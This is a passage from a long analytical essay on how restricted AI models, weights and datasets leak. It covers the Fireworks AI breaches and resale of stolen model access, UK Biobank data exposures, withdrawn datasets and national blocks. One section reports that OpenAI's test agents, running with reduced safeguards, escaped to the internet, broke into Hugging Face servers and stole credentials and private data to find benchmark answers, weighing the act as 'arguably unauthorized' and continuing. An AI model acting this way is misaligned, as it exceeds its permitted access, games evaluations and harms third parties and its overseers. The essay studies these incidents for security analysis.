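A company that runs AI models for other businesses usually holds its customers' data, keys to some of their other systems and any models they have customised. One break-in can therefore expose many customers' private material. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs open models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026.

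### The Fireworks breaches

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to its systems. It published its first notice on 9 October, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report for a Chinese technology site. The intruder had reached "secrets" in a limited number of customer accounts. These are keys that customers store so that their programs can log in to other services. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the first notice with a later one and records that Fireworks at first had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or requests.

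The second notice, on 9 November, reported a much more serious breach. By then Fireworks had hired Unit 42, the investigations team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They found that the early-October intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

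| | First notice (9 October) | Second notice (9 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets stored by customers | Reached | Reached |
| Account and billing information | No sign of access | Reached |
| Datasets | No evidence of access | Reached in a limited set of accounts |
| Model weights | No evidence of access | Incomplete weights reached in a limited set of accounts |
| Requests to models and their answers | No evidence of access | No evidence of access |

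Fireworks also disclosed a second intrusion. On 23 October criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day an intruder used that provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program there, which exposed more customer data, according to the notice quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that this breach included tens of thousands of files. 杨 reported that Fireworks detected the breach the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

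Fireworks traces the loss of datasets and weights to the first intrusion, so the second doesn't explain why the first notice was so inaccurate. The notice probably matched what the company knew after three days. But customers who read it would have concluded that their models were safe, and had to wait another month to learn otherwise.

It is unclear how much the stolen weights were worth. "Incomplete" could mean that the thieves copied only part of a file, which may be useless, or that they took a partly trained model, which can work quite well. Fireworks mainly runs models whose original weights anyone can download, so the thieves probably got customers' own adapted versions. That would hurt the customers but add little to what the public can already do with AI.

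### How the breach reached customers

The keys and data did more visible damage than the weights. Uber had built a cloud storage area for Fireworks. According to David's timeline, somebody used Fireworks' credentials to read driving-licence data there on 7 October, a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse and begun to contain it. The credentials were valid, and Uber's alerts never went off. Uber cut the connection on 9 October, when it heard from Fireworks.

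Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had to wait longer. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data with no customer information in it. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted everything it kept at Fireworks the day after. On 6 November, four days after its first notice, Fireworks said that customer data might be involved after all. The final dataset, which Notion received on 8 November, contained transcripts of customers' conversations with Notion's AI assistant. The breach affected under 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who had written them.

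Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, suffered the longest chain of losses. It had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from coding sessions, most of them from 2025. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes what followed:

- The intruder copied session records belonging to fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not turned on Cursor's privacy setting.
- A few of those records contained working credentials, which opened some of Cursor's business tools, archived source code and customer-support emails.
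- On 29 October the intruder used another stolen credential to replace Anthropic's coding extension in Cursor's marketplace with a malicious copy. It stayed up for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received it.

Cursor last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked the attempt. David cautions that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three companies' losses, though all three point to Fireworks.

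None of the three had any say in how Fireworks protected its credentials. The Mythos breach in April also came through a supplier. Unlike LLaMA's recipients, a single supplier may hold keys for thousands of other companies, and a breach exposes them all at once.

### Stealing access and selling it on

The criminals behind the Fireworks breach seem to have wanted access to models more than the models themselves. Fireworks linked the activity to a financially motivated group that practises LLMjacking, security firms' term for taking over a company's account with an AI provider and selling the use of it to others. The company is billed for the buyers' usage.

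Google's threat-intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response firm, described the trade in early November 2026. Mandiant had dealt with several cases that year, in finance, retail, technology and transport, on three continents. Greig reported that fraudulent charges in individual incidents passed $100,000 in a single day, and that at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone cut off access.

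These sums are what the victims' accounts were charged at official prices. The thieves presumably earned much less, because a reseller who pays nothing for access can charge far less than the provider and still profit. This is one reason why resold access to language models tends to be cheap, while smuggled chips, which the smuggler has to buy, sell at a premium.

The investigators also found the trade becoming more specialised, with some groups breaking in and passing the access to others, who resell it. This should make stolen access easier to buy for people who couldn't steal it themselves. Some demand comes from users a provider has shut out, including those in China.

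Restrictions are harder to enforce against stolen accounts than against false ones, because identity checks and regional blocks examine the customer, and a stolen account belongs to a genuine customer who may have paid their bills for years. The provider has to notice a change in how the account is used or wait for the victim to notice the bill.

The provider can cancel a stolen key once somebody notices the theft. Until then, the buyer can use the model only with the safeguards on the victim's account. Most accounts have the ordinary safeguards, so stolen access helps people barred from using the model more than it helps would-be hackers. An account from an organisation that Anthropic has approved for Mythos would be more useful to a hacker, because Anthropic has lifted some of the safeguards for those organisations.

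### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The test, called ExploitGym, was a set of 898 tasks that OpenAI was using to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the models as agents, meaning that they could carry out actions on a computer by themselves. They had no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public models carry. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks. On 8 July, agents got onto the internet anyway, and several of them worked out that Hugging Face might store solutions.

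Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) at first described the loss as "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. OpenAI's technical report in August gave more detail. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took:

- a private archive from CyberGym, a related security test, and a much larger private CyberGym file from a user's account
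- rows from other private datasets, including ten from one used to evaluate models
- four private code repositories
- credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, internal network and staff messaging system.

They also put some of the private data into public datasets on the same site, and in one case encrypted it. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

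Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, and concluded that they were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out real threats from routine alerts, detected them. The company announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible.

OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had got any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity on its own network set off an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI connected that activity to the intrusion. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true, but the discovery came 11 days after the agents got out and six days after the intrusion ended.

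Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several earlier warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the same set of tests, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Unlike the other determined users in these cases, the system had no money or job to lose, and the threat of prosecution did not deter it. Most of its actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), but each failure set it back very little and it tried something else. Some agents recognised the problem with what they were doing. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution.

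The break-in also did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already got the answer the test asked for by cheating in an easier way. They kept going because they had read that the test would also check how they found the answer, but OpenAI's version did not check this.

OpenAI's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls this the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". One case isn't enough to estimate how often this will happen again, and these models were running with reduced safeguards. But it shows that a dataset's private setting now has to keep out both people and software that tries to get the data without being instructed to.

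Restrictions also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's hosted models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security users. A company that joins such a programme only after a break-in lacks this access during its initial response to the attack.

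### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of how well a company should protect its weights use a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the full report behind the summary by the security firm Irregular mentioned earlier. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defined a security level for each class. A company at level 3, for example, could probably stop most attacks of the third class and everything below it.

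| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
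| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies.

Laboratories have been more willing to publish security targets than to say which level they have reached. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4, it aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. Its policy explicitly excluded the most sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. This is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used the same scale and recommended level 2 for several dangerous abilities, rising to level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. In August 2026 OpenAI promised tighter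 control over who can access its weights, but did not say where it stood on the scale.

The leading laboratories' stated security goals in 2025 mostly did not include stopping a determined state. A restriction on who may use a model can't be more secure than the file that holds the model's weights, and these protections were not built to stop the states it is most important to exclude.

The table also needs adjusting for attackers like OpenAI's agents, because RAND measured effort in people and months. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands in one part of a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face was not guarding a laboratory's best weights, so this doesn't show which of RAND's levels the agents could have beaten. But if AI can do the work of a skilled team cheaply, more people can mount the attacks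 that RAND placed in the third class, and a company can fall on RAND's scale even if its security stays the same.

### Has anyone stolen a flagship model?

There appears to be no public report of anyone stealing the weights of a leading laboratory's flagship model. The Fireworks thieves took customers' files, and Miqu was an old Mistral model that a customer's employee leaked in 2024.

OpenAI kept a 2023 break-in from the public for more than a year. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system early the previous year and taken details about the design of its technology, though not from the systems where it builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. Uber, by contrast, filed notices with state attorneys general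 within about a month because the stolen data included people's driving licences. Breach-notification laws mostly cover personal data and don't clearly apply to model weights.

The lack of reports is evidence against a long series of thefts, but only weak evidence against one or two. Suppose each theft independently has a 25% chance of becoming public, the rate that Epoch AI borrowed for chip smuggling. The chance of hearing nothing would then be 75% after one theft, about 42% after three and about 6% after ten. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, ten thefts would still go unreported about 35% of the time.

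The chance of discovery also depends on the thief. Someone who steals weights to show off will post them, as happened with LLaMA, and the theft will be widely known within days. A criminal who wants a ransom has to tell at least the victim, and one who sells copies has to tell the buyers. It is fairly safe to conclude that none of these thieves has a current flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An intelligence service would run the model on its own computers and say nothing, and a laboratory that discovered the theft might also have reasons to keep quiet. The detection rate for that kind of theft could be close to zero, in which case the absence of reports is hardly evidence that it hasn't happened.

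## Datasets that were withdrawn or given only to approved researchers

Most people who hold a restricted dataset downloaded it while it was public or got a copy from its owner. An owner who later wants to stop its use has to persuade all of them to delete it, or persuade everyone else to stop accepting work based on it.

### Face datasets that stayed in use

In April 2019, two widely used image datasets of people disappeared from their official websites. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about ten million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, gathered from the web to train face recognition. DukeMTMC contained camera footage of people on Duke University's campus, which researchers used to train software that follows a person from one camera to the next. Critics had objected to how the creators collected the images and how others were using them.

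Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied how often papers used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets were withdrawn. For each dataset, they found about 1,400 papers that cited it or a known derivative, meaning a dataset or model built from it. One of the three then read a fifth of these papers and recorded which had used the data. Counting derivatives, the sampled papers published in 2020, the first full calendar year after the withdrawal, contained 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. Multiplying by five gives about 270 and 365 uses that year. The true numbers are probably higher, because the team knew it had missed some derivatives and did not look for uses outside published research.

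The DukeMTMC figure is more surprising because Peng and colleagues could not find the original dataset anywhere. The withdrawal had apparently removed the original, but researchers were mostly using a derivative made by automatically cropping images of people from the footage. Two derived datasets containing the original images were still available. For MS-Celeb-1M, the original and five derived datasets were still available, and 20 code repositories offered models trained on it.

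Some of these researchers may not have known that anything was wrong. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research rules, but the apology did not appear on the dataset's page, which stopped loading. The MS-Celeb-1M licence, which banned redistribution and commercial use, disappeared along with the official website. Of 21 repositories with models trained on the data, only three passed the noncommercial restriction on to users.

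There is little later evidence. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022 and compared this with the 21 in the earlier study, but the two studies counted different things. The 21 were repositories offering trained models, whereas the later study searched by name for systems that used the dataset, so it would miss derivatives with other names. Use probably declined as newer datasets appeared, but these numbers can't show by how much.

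### Books3 and LAION-5B

Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, came out in 2020 and became part of the Pile, a large public dataset for training language models. Its main host removed it in August 2023 after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish group that represents publishers and authors. By then other people had copies, and several developers had trained models on it, including Meta, which listed Books3 among the training data for LLaMA. LLaMA's weights had leaked in March 2023, five months before the removal, so anyone who downloaded them already had a model trained on the books.

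Deleting a training file does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Removing the books' influence would require retraining the model without them, which is expensive, and few developers would do it voluntarily. Anthropic had also downloaded Books3, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books from two larger pirate libraries. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy its copies of those files but did not require it to destroy its models.

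LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B in March 2022 as a list of links to more than five billion captioned images, and Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that over 3,000 of the links led to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations.

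Distributing the dataset as a list of links helped limit access to the illegal images. Someone with an old copy of the list could fetch only the images that were still online, so removing an illegal image at its source also made its link useless, though this did not affect people who had already downloaded the image. Researchers also had good reasons to switch to the new version, since the old one carried a serious legal risk and the two were almost identical. Nobody seems to have measured how many switched.

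The models were harder to deal with. The Stanford report recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. The company that had published version 1.5 deleted the model's official page in August 2024, but by then users had been copying and adapting the weights for almost two years.

| Dataset | Public from | Withdrawn | Official replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
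| MS-Celeb-1M | 2016 | April 2019 | None |
| DukeMTMC | 2016 | April 2019 | None |
| Books3 | 2020 | August 2023 | None |
| LAION-5B | March 2022 | December 2023 | Cleaned version, August 2024 |

All four datasets had been public for at least 21 months before they were withdrawn. Their reappearance is unsurprising, since Microsoft's WizardLM-2 model reappeared after being public for only about a day.

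Withdrawal also makes a dataset harder to study. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION-5B's smaller predecessor, found serious problems but argued against retracting it, because large institutions held comparable datasets that outsiders couldn't see. Outsiders found the illegal links in LAION-5B because they could inspect the list, which partly supports this view. Still, LAION could hardly continue distributing links it knew to be illegal, and the cleaned version let researchers keep studying nearly everything else.

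### UK Biobank's approved researchers

An owner who approves each recipient at least knows whom to ask for the data back. UK Biobank, a British charity, holds health information on 500,000 people who joined between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions, gave biological samples and agreed to let researchers follow their medical records. According to the editorial *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data and contributed to over 18,000 papers.

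UK Biobank (2026) set out its rules for access in a report by its oversight committee. Universities, charities, governments and companies in almost any country can apply if they want to do health research in the public interest. An institution needs a record of such research and must not be in a country under British, American or EU sanctions. Its staff also check each researcher's background. The institution then signs a non-negotiable three-year contract, promising to keep the data secure, not to sell it or pass it on, to report every year and to delete its copy when the project ends. Researchers never receive names, addresses or health service numbers, and a code stands in for each person.

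This is far stricter than the access controls on most AI models, but between 2012 and 2024 researchers on more than 4,000 projects still downloaded a copy of the data.

The best-documented leaks were accidents. Journals often require researchers to publish their computer code, and some researchers uploaded participants' records along with it. UK Biobank warned about this as early as 2022, in *Use of 3rd party code-sharing repositories (e.g. GitHub)*. In March 2026 a Guardian investigation, summarised in Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, reported dozens of exposures. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. By April, a privacy researcher who posts as Cynddl had counted 110 legal notices from UK Biobank, aimed at 197 code repositories belonging to 170 developers (*UK Biobank health data keeps ending up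 on GitHub*).

If all 170 were approved researchers, they make up about 0.8% of the 22,000. At that rate, the formula used for LLaMA gives a 54% chance of at least one leak among 100 recipients and over 99.9% among 1,000. The rate is rough because some of the developers may have copied the files from somebody else, and the count leaves out any exposure that UK Biobank never found. But the numbers of known leakers and recipients are rarely both available, and as far as anyone knows, these people weren't trying to leak the data.

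UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, reassured participants that there was no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified" in 14 years (Collins, 2026). The word "unwillingly" excludes one volunteer who had agreed to let a Guardian reporter look for their hospital records. The reporter found them using the volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, which a relative or colleague might also know.

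The oversight committee puts known identifications at fewer than one in 500,000 over 14 years. That figure counts only cases UK Biobank has heard about, and someone who looks up an acquaintance's diagnosis has no reason to report it. The committee admits that there is little hard evidence on the risk and has recommended research into it. The risk also lasts much longer than for a leaked model, because a diagnosis can stay sensitive for life, while better models overtake a leaked one within a year or two.

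### Records offered for sale

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on an online marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Nearly all offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and one advertised data on all 500,000 people.

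UK Biobank compared samples of the data with its own systems and traced the data to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two of the three cases, the project leader said that someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's account to export the data. One was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee. The third case is still unclear, because a screenshot in the listing matched one hospital's project but the dataset itself had gone to a project at another hospital.

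Alibaba had removed the listings by 21 April, a week after the tip-off, and now searches for new ones automatically. UK Biobank banned four hospitals. Hallam (2026) reported in *UK* that UK Biobank shut down the online platform researchers use to analyse the data on 23 April, the same day a minister told Parliament about the listings.

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. However, a firm working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of genuine records linked to one of the listings, and a hospital that contacted another seller obtained a dataset that also proved genuine. If the sellers gave data to people who were investigating them, they could have given it to others. The committee acknowledges that its account relies heavily on what the hospitals told it, which it had little chance to check.

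The committee's independent risk expert concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the listings without the tip-off. UK Biobank was already paying a company to monitor the internet for its data, but none of its controls detected any of the listings. The sellers advertised publicly, so the detection rate for copies shared privately could easily be below the 25% that Epoch AI assumed for smuggled chips.

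### Secure data environments

The exported records had come from a secure data environment, a system that was supposed to prevent downloads. The data's owner controls the system, and approved researchers analyse the data inside it and take away only their results. This is roughly how an API lets people use a model without downloading its weights. UK Biobank opened its version, the Research Analysis Platform, to all researchers in 2021 and made it the default in 2024.

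The platform blocked downloads of the original files, but researchers still needed to export tables and charts for their papers, and nothing checked whether a file of "results" contained people's records. UK Biobank knew about this gap before April and was already buying an automatic checking system, which it calls an airlock.

| | Download (2012–2024) | Platform without an airlock (2024–April 2026) | Platform with an airlock (planned) |
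|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | UK Biobank and every recipient | UK Biobank, plus anyone who exports it | UK Biobank |
| What stops copying | The contract | The contract and a block on original files | A check on every file that leaves |
| What a ban achieves | The institution promises to delete its copy | Access ends, but exported copies remain | Access ends |

Even without the airlock, the platform had some advantages over downloads. UK Biobank could shut it within hours and has access logs going back to mid-2024. The platform should also prevent most accidental uploads, since researchers who never had the records on their own machines can't upload them along with their code.

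The genome sequences are the most encouraging evidence. UK Biobank never let researchers download them, and all the exported data it identified was in ordinary tables. The sequences run to petabytes (millions of gigabytes), so their size may have protected them as much as the rules did.

An airlock doesn't stop someone using a colleague's account from reading whatever the colleague can read, or from copying some of it by hand. The committee warns that a model trained on participants' records might later reproduce them in response to the right prompts, so a researcher who takes the weights out of the platform could be taking some of the records too. Checking a table for individual patients is fairly simple, but it is much harder to tell which records could be recovered from a large file of weights. Keeping everything in one place also creates a target for outsiders, as the thefts from Hugging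 Face and Fireworks showed, though the committee found no sign that hacking played a part in April.

The platform also does not control copies that researchers downloaded earlier. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted theirs after their contracts ended. About 1,200 projects could still lawfully hold downloaded data in April 2026. UK Biobank's contract lets it audit them, and Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, made proof of compliance a condition of regaining access to the platform. This gives institutions a strong reason to confirm deletion in writing, but somewhat less reason to check every old hard drive before they do.

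Inoue (2026) argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that the April listings are evidence that checks before access need to be followed by continuing oversight. That seems right, because the sellers in two of the three cases had never gone through UK Biobank's checks, so stricter vetting of applicants would not have caught them.

### What closing the platform cost

When UK Biobank shut the platform, it emailed 28,582 researchers and stopped all running analyses. It told them to expect access again in early May, but later promised a phased reopening from September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that on 22 October, six months after the closure, Collins announced that an outside security firm had approved the platform. UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that control the health records. By December it was preparing users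 for a staged return, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026).

Researchers complained about missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funding milestones. UK Biobank has extended every project by six months and isn't charging for data storage during the closure. It also stopped accepting new projects and postponed its next data release to the first half of 2027 (*When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026). Under the reopening plan, returning researchers will at first be unable to export any results. UK Biobank will then check results manually and release only a limited amount until the automatic airlock is ready. The committee estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

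The closure did prevent further exports from the platform, though nobody knows how many there would have been. It could not affect the copies already outside, and it did the most harm to the wrong people, because researchers who had moved to the platform lost access while projects with older downloads still had their data. Much of the research could have continued if researchers had been allowed to analyse the data without exporting anything, and UK Biobank planned to reopen the platform on that basis. But in April it didn't have controls that would reliably stop exports, so it had to build them first.

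The committee also worried about losing participants' trust. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing, fewer than the 166 who left after earlier news stories about Chinese researchers' access to the data. More might have withdrawn if UK Biobank had kept the platform open, but there is little sign in these figures that participants were about to leave in large numbers.

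The airlock looks worth the money. It delays results, but it lets researchers do nearly all the work they did before and closes the route the sellers used. A shutdown of more than six months is much harder to justify by the leakage it prevented. The better argument for the shutdown is that UK Biobank depends on public bodies for health records, and they might otherwise have stopped supplying them.

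### Hazardous biological data

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would control access to a small part of biological data, because AI models trained on it could help someone cause serious harm. One of them, Biosecurity Data Levels, takes its name and structure from the safety levels of biology laboratories. It would leave most data open and set requirements for the rest that rise with the danger, from identifying users to restricting use to vetted researchers working in a secure environment.

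The proposals concentrate on new data, and the face datasets help to explain why. Once data has been public for years, anyone refused by the official source can usually get a copy elsewhere. A developer can leave hazardous data out of a model's training, but if both the weights and the data are public, other people can train the model on that data later. Restricting data that is already public might still discourage casual users, but it would inconvenience every scientist who uses the data for ordinary work.

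New data starts out in one place, so its producers can keep it in a secure environment from the first day, as UK Biobank did with its genome sequences, and never hand out a copy. They can also keep the number of users small, though UK Biobank could not do this without losing much of its value to medicine.

Even then, as with models, the protection lasts only until somebody else publishes an equivalent dataset. This could take years if the experiments are expensive and need rare skills, but a well-funded state could probably repeat them sooner. Journals and funders would also have to cooperate, since many require scientists to publish their data.

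How much these restrictions hinder research depends mostly on how much data is in the restricted tiers. Officials can release restricted data later but can't take back data they have released, so they will tend to err towards restriction. That bias is reasonable for a narrow set of new and clearly dangerous data. If the category grew to cover data that many laboratories need, it could hold up a lot of research, as the delays at UK Biobank suggest.

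## VPN use and ChatGPT use under national blocks

A national block shuts out millions of people, and researchers can estimate how many get around it by surveying some of them or looking for traces of their activity. Such estimates are rarely possible for leaked weights or datasets. Researchers have measured four cases reasonably well: China's block on foreign websites, Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT, Britain's age checks for adult material, and OpenAI's refusal to offer ChatGPT in China and several other countries.

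The usual tool for getting past a national block is a VPN, a service that routes a user's traffic through another place, so that the user appears to be there. It is tempting to count VPN users and divide by the population. But most countries contain a great many people who would never have used the blocked service, and the block can't take credit for their absence. A more useful measure is:

leak rate = people who get past the block ÷ people who would use the service without it

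The numerator of this fraction is hard to count. Most disagreements about whether national blocks work are about the denominator, which nobody can observe directly.

### China's firewall

China has run the Great Firewall since 2003. It blocks many foreign websites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook. *Evading the Locknet* (Batke and Edelson) collects recent estimates of how many people get round it, and *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) cites several older ones.

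| Date of estimate | Share getting round the firewall | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 3% of internet users (regular buyers of tools) | Chen and Yang |
| 2012 | 1% to 8% of internet users | Chen and Yang |
| 2015 | About 5% of urban residents | Chen and Yang |
| 2015 and 2018 | About 30% of internet users | Batke and Edelson |
| 2022 | About 3% of internet users | Batke and Edelson |

Batke and Edelson think the drop from 30% to 3% probably reflects a crackdown on VPNs that began in 2017, though they warn that many of the estimates come from small samples, online surveys or unexplained methods. The older figures call for even more caution, because two estimates for 2015 differ by a factor of six. The tenfold fall after 2018 could therefore be largely due to a change in who made the estimates and what they counted.

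Better evidence of a decline comes from one free tool's own count of its users in China, which fell from more than 4 million a month at the start of 2023 to fewer than half a million two years later. Some of the users who left presumably moved to paid services, which are cheap (about $2 to $26 a month) and spread by word of mouth.

None of these figures measures how many people wanted to get past the firewall but couldn't. Chen and Yang found a way to measure this by giving away access. In late 2015 they recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing, of whom 331, or about 18%, were already using a tool to get around the firewall. That share is several times most of the national estimates, which is unsurprising for young, educated people in the capital.

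They divided the other 1,476 students at random. A group of 963 received a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable tool that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up, and the remaining 513 did not. For the first four months, 650 of the students with free access were also encouraged to read foreign news, first with newsletters about blocked news sites and then with four quizzes. The quizzes paid $2.50 for a right answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition.

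Nearly half of the students never used the free tool. Almost none of those who did spent time on blocked news sites unless they had received the encouragement. Fear doesn't seem to explain this, since the students knew that the service logged their browsing of foreign sites, and most of them still used it to view pornography at least once.

Chen and Yang reported in an early draft that the encouraged students still spent 435% more time on foreign news sites after the quizzes had ended, a large increase because the students had started from almost nothing. In the published version of 2019, Chen and Yang put the difference at 3.4 minutes a week. Still, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the free subscription ran out, and the students who had read foreign news became more sceptical of the government.

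These results allow a rough leak rate with a sensible denominator. About 18% of the students had got past the firewall by themselves. Slightly over half of the other 82% did so once somebody handed them a free tool, which adds about 43%. So about 61% of the students would use the open internet if it were free and easy, and 18 ÷ 61 is about 30%. In other words, the firewall, along with the cost and bother of getting round it, was keeping out roughly 70% of the students who had any use for what was behind it. (This assumes that the students who signed up for the study were typical, and that a free subscription is a fair stand-in for having no firewall.)

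The firewall had to stop far fewer people from reading political news, because hardly anyone looked for it. Yang told the American Economic Association that people had long treated censorship as "just a story about the supply of information" and needed to think about demand too. Similarly, Batke and Edelson say Chinese apps meet most everyday needs so well that many people rarely come across a blocked site. The government can therefore tolerate a good deal of circumvention. According to Chen and Yang, it was technically able to disrupt circumvention tools far more than it did, but on most days it left them alone, presumably because businesses in China relied on them.

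Domestic alternatives make a block on a leading AI model more effective only if they are nearly as good as the blocked model. In early 2023, the public in China had no legal equivalent of ChatGPT.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is a useful case because it began almost overnight in a country where people were already using the service. The Italian data protection authority announced on 31 March 2023 that it was blocking ChatGPT over OpenAI's handling of personal data. The ban lasted until 28 April.

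Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used public GitHub records to compare about 1,800 programmers in Italy with about 6,400 in Austria and France. They concentrated on releases, which are finished versions of a program published for others to install. On the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile were about 50% less likely to publish a release than the comparison with the other countries would predict. Over the next three working days, there was no significant difference.

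The 50% estimate is uncertain. The chance that one of these programmers would publish a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Given the margin of error, the true fall could have been anywhere from about 10% to about 90%. The programmers' total activity on GitHub did not measurably change, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect on any measure. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of output on each of the two groups, and of the eight results, only the fall in releases was statistically significant.

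There is stronger evidence that Italians looked for a way round the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day, searches about VPNs in Italy were 52.2 percentage points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky's model predicted from searches in other EU countries. Google rescales its search figures to run from 0 to 1 within each country and period, so the rise was about half of that scale, not half of Italians or half of all searches. It faded over the next three days, as one would expect if people had either found a VPN or given up.

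Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from by passing it through volunteers' computers. Use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder to detect and block, rose by about 9.4% that week, while use of the ordinary ones hardly changed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that programmers lost a couple of days finding a way round the ban and then carried on as before. This is plausible, but their data don't record anyone using ChatGPT through a VPN, and output would also have recovered if the programmers had gone back to working without ChatGPT. The study therefore can't give a leak rate. It does show that people reacted quickly, since the surge in searches came on the first working day.

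The ban still led OpenAI to give users more information about how it used their data, and more control over it, before the service came back. A regulator that blocks a service to put pressure on the company doesn't need to stop every user, because the company loses business as long as most of its customers stay away.

### Age checks in Britain

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites that allow pornography to check that users are adults, for example by estimating their age from a picture of their face or by matching them to a photo ID. The rules protect users in Britain, so somebody who appears to be abroad can often avoid the check.

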